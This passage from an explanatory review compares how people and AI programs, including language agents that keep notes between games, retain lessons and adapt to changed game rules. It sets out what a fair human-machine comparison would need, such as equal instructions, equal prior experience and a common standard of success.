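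Guo and colleagues ran the same games with four language agents, programs in which a language model keeps notes or lessons from earlier games. Each agent played 128 games. The agents improved irregularly and often lost their gains. They wrote down sensible principles, such as watching for threats or blocking bottlenecks, but didn't reliably check their moves against these principles. The findings agree with Epoch AI's results from Earthborne Rangers.

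The rules never changed during the experiment, so it shows that people retain lessons better than these agents do, not that they adapt better to a change. Retaining lessons well could even hurt people after a change, as it did Luchins's puzzle solvers. The study also left out programs whose weights change through practice, which can eventually surpass people at such games but need to play many more games to do so.

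### What a fair comparison would need

Most comparisons between people and programs favour one side for reasons that have little to do with adaptability. People often receive a description of the change, as the race players and at least some of the Atari players did, while the Atari programs had only the screen. A fair test would give the description to both or to neither. Programs that take no instructions can't use a description, but that limitation is different from learning slowly.

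Earlier experience is harder to equalise. Pulick and colleagues gave their algorithms no training beforehand because the people were also seeing the game for the first time. But those people had spent decades sorting objects and following sequences. A language model trained on much of the written record is a closer match to them, although its experience comes mostly from text and may include the game being tested. Bier and colleagues also note that researchers can reset a program and test it again from the same starting point, whereas they need a new person for every trial.

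The biggest difference between the human and machine cases is the standard of success. By everyday standards, a person has adapted if they play legal, sensible chess after being told that stalemate now wins. Researchers usually compare a program with its own earlier level or with a specialist. For instance, the Hex network that failed at misère Hex faced an opponent trained on that game. The bridge experts were compared with novices, which is a much easier test. In a test like the Hex one, they would have played people who had practised only the altered bridge for a comparable time, and they might well have lost at first.

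Bier and colleagues propose a way around some of these problems. They look for pairs of rules where people find one rule harder and machines find the other harder, rather than comparing how fast each learns. It then doesn't matter that one learner needs ten games and the other a million. For example, people found the strict clockwise rule easier than the loose one, while the algorithms found it harder.

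Researchers could use the same approach to study rule changes by teaching people and programs one rule, switching to another, and recording how much the first helped or hindered learning the second. Repeating this with many pairs of rules would show which changes are hard for people, programs, or both. Bier and colleagues planned to test this kind of transfer, but the 2023 experiments measured only how players learned a single rule from scratch.
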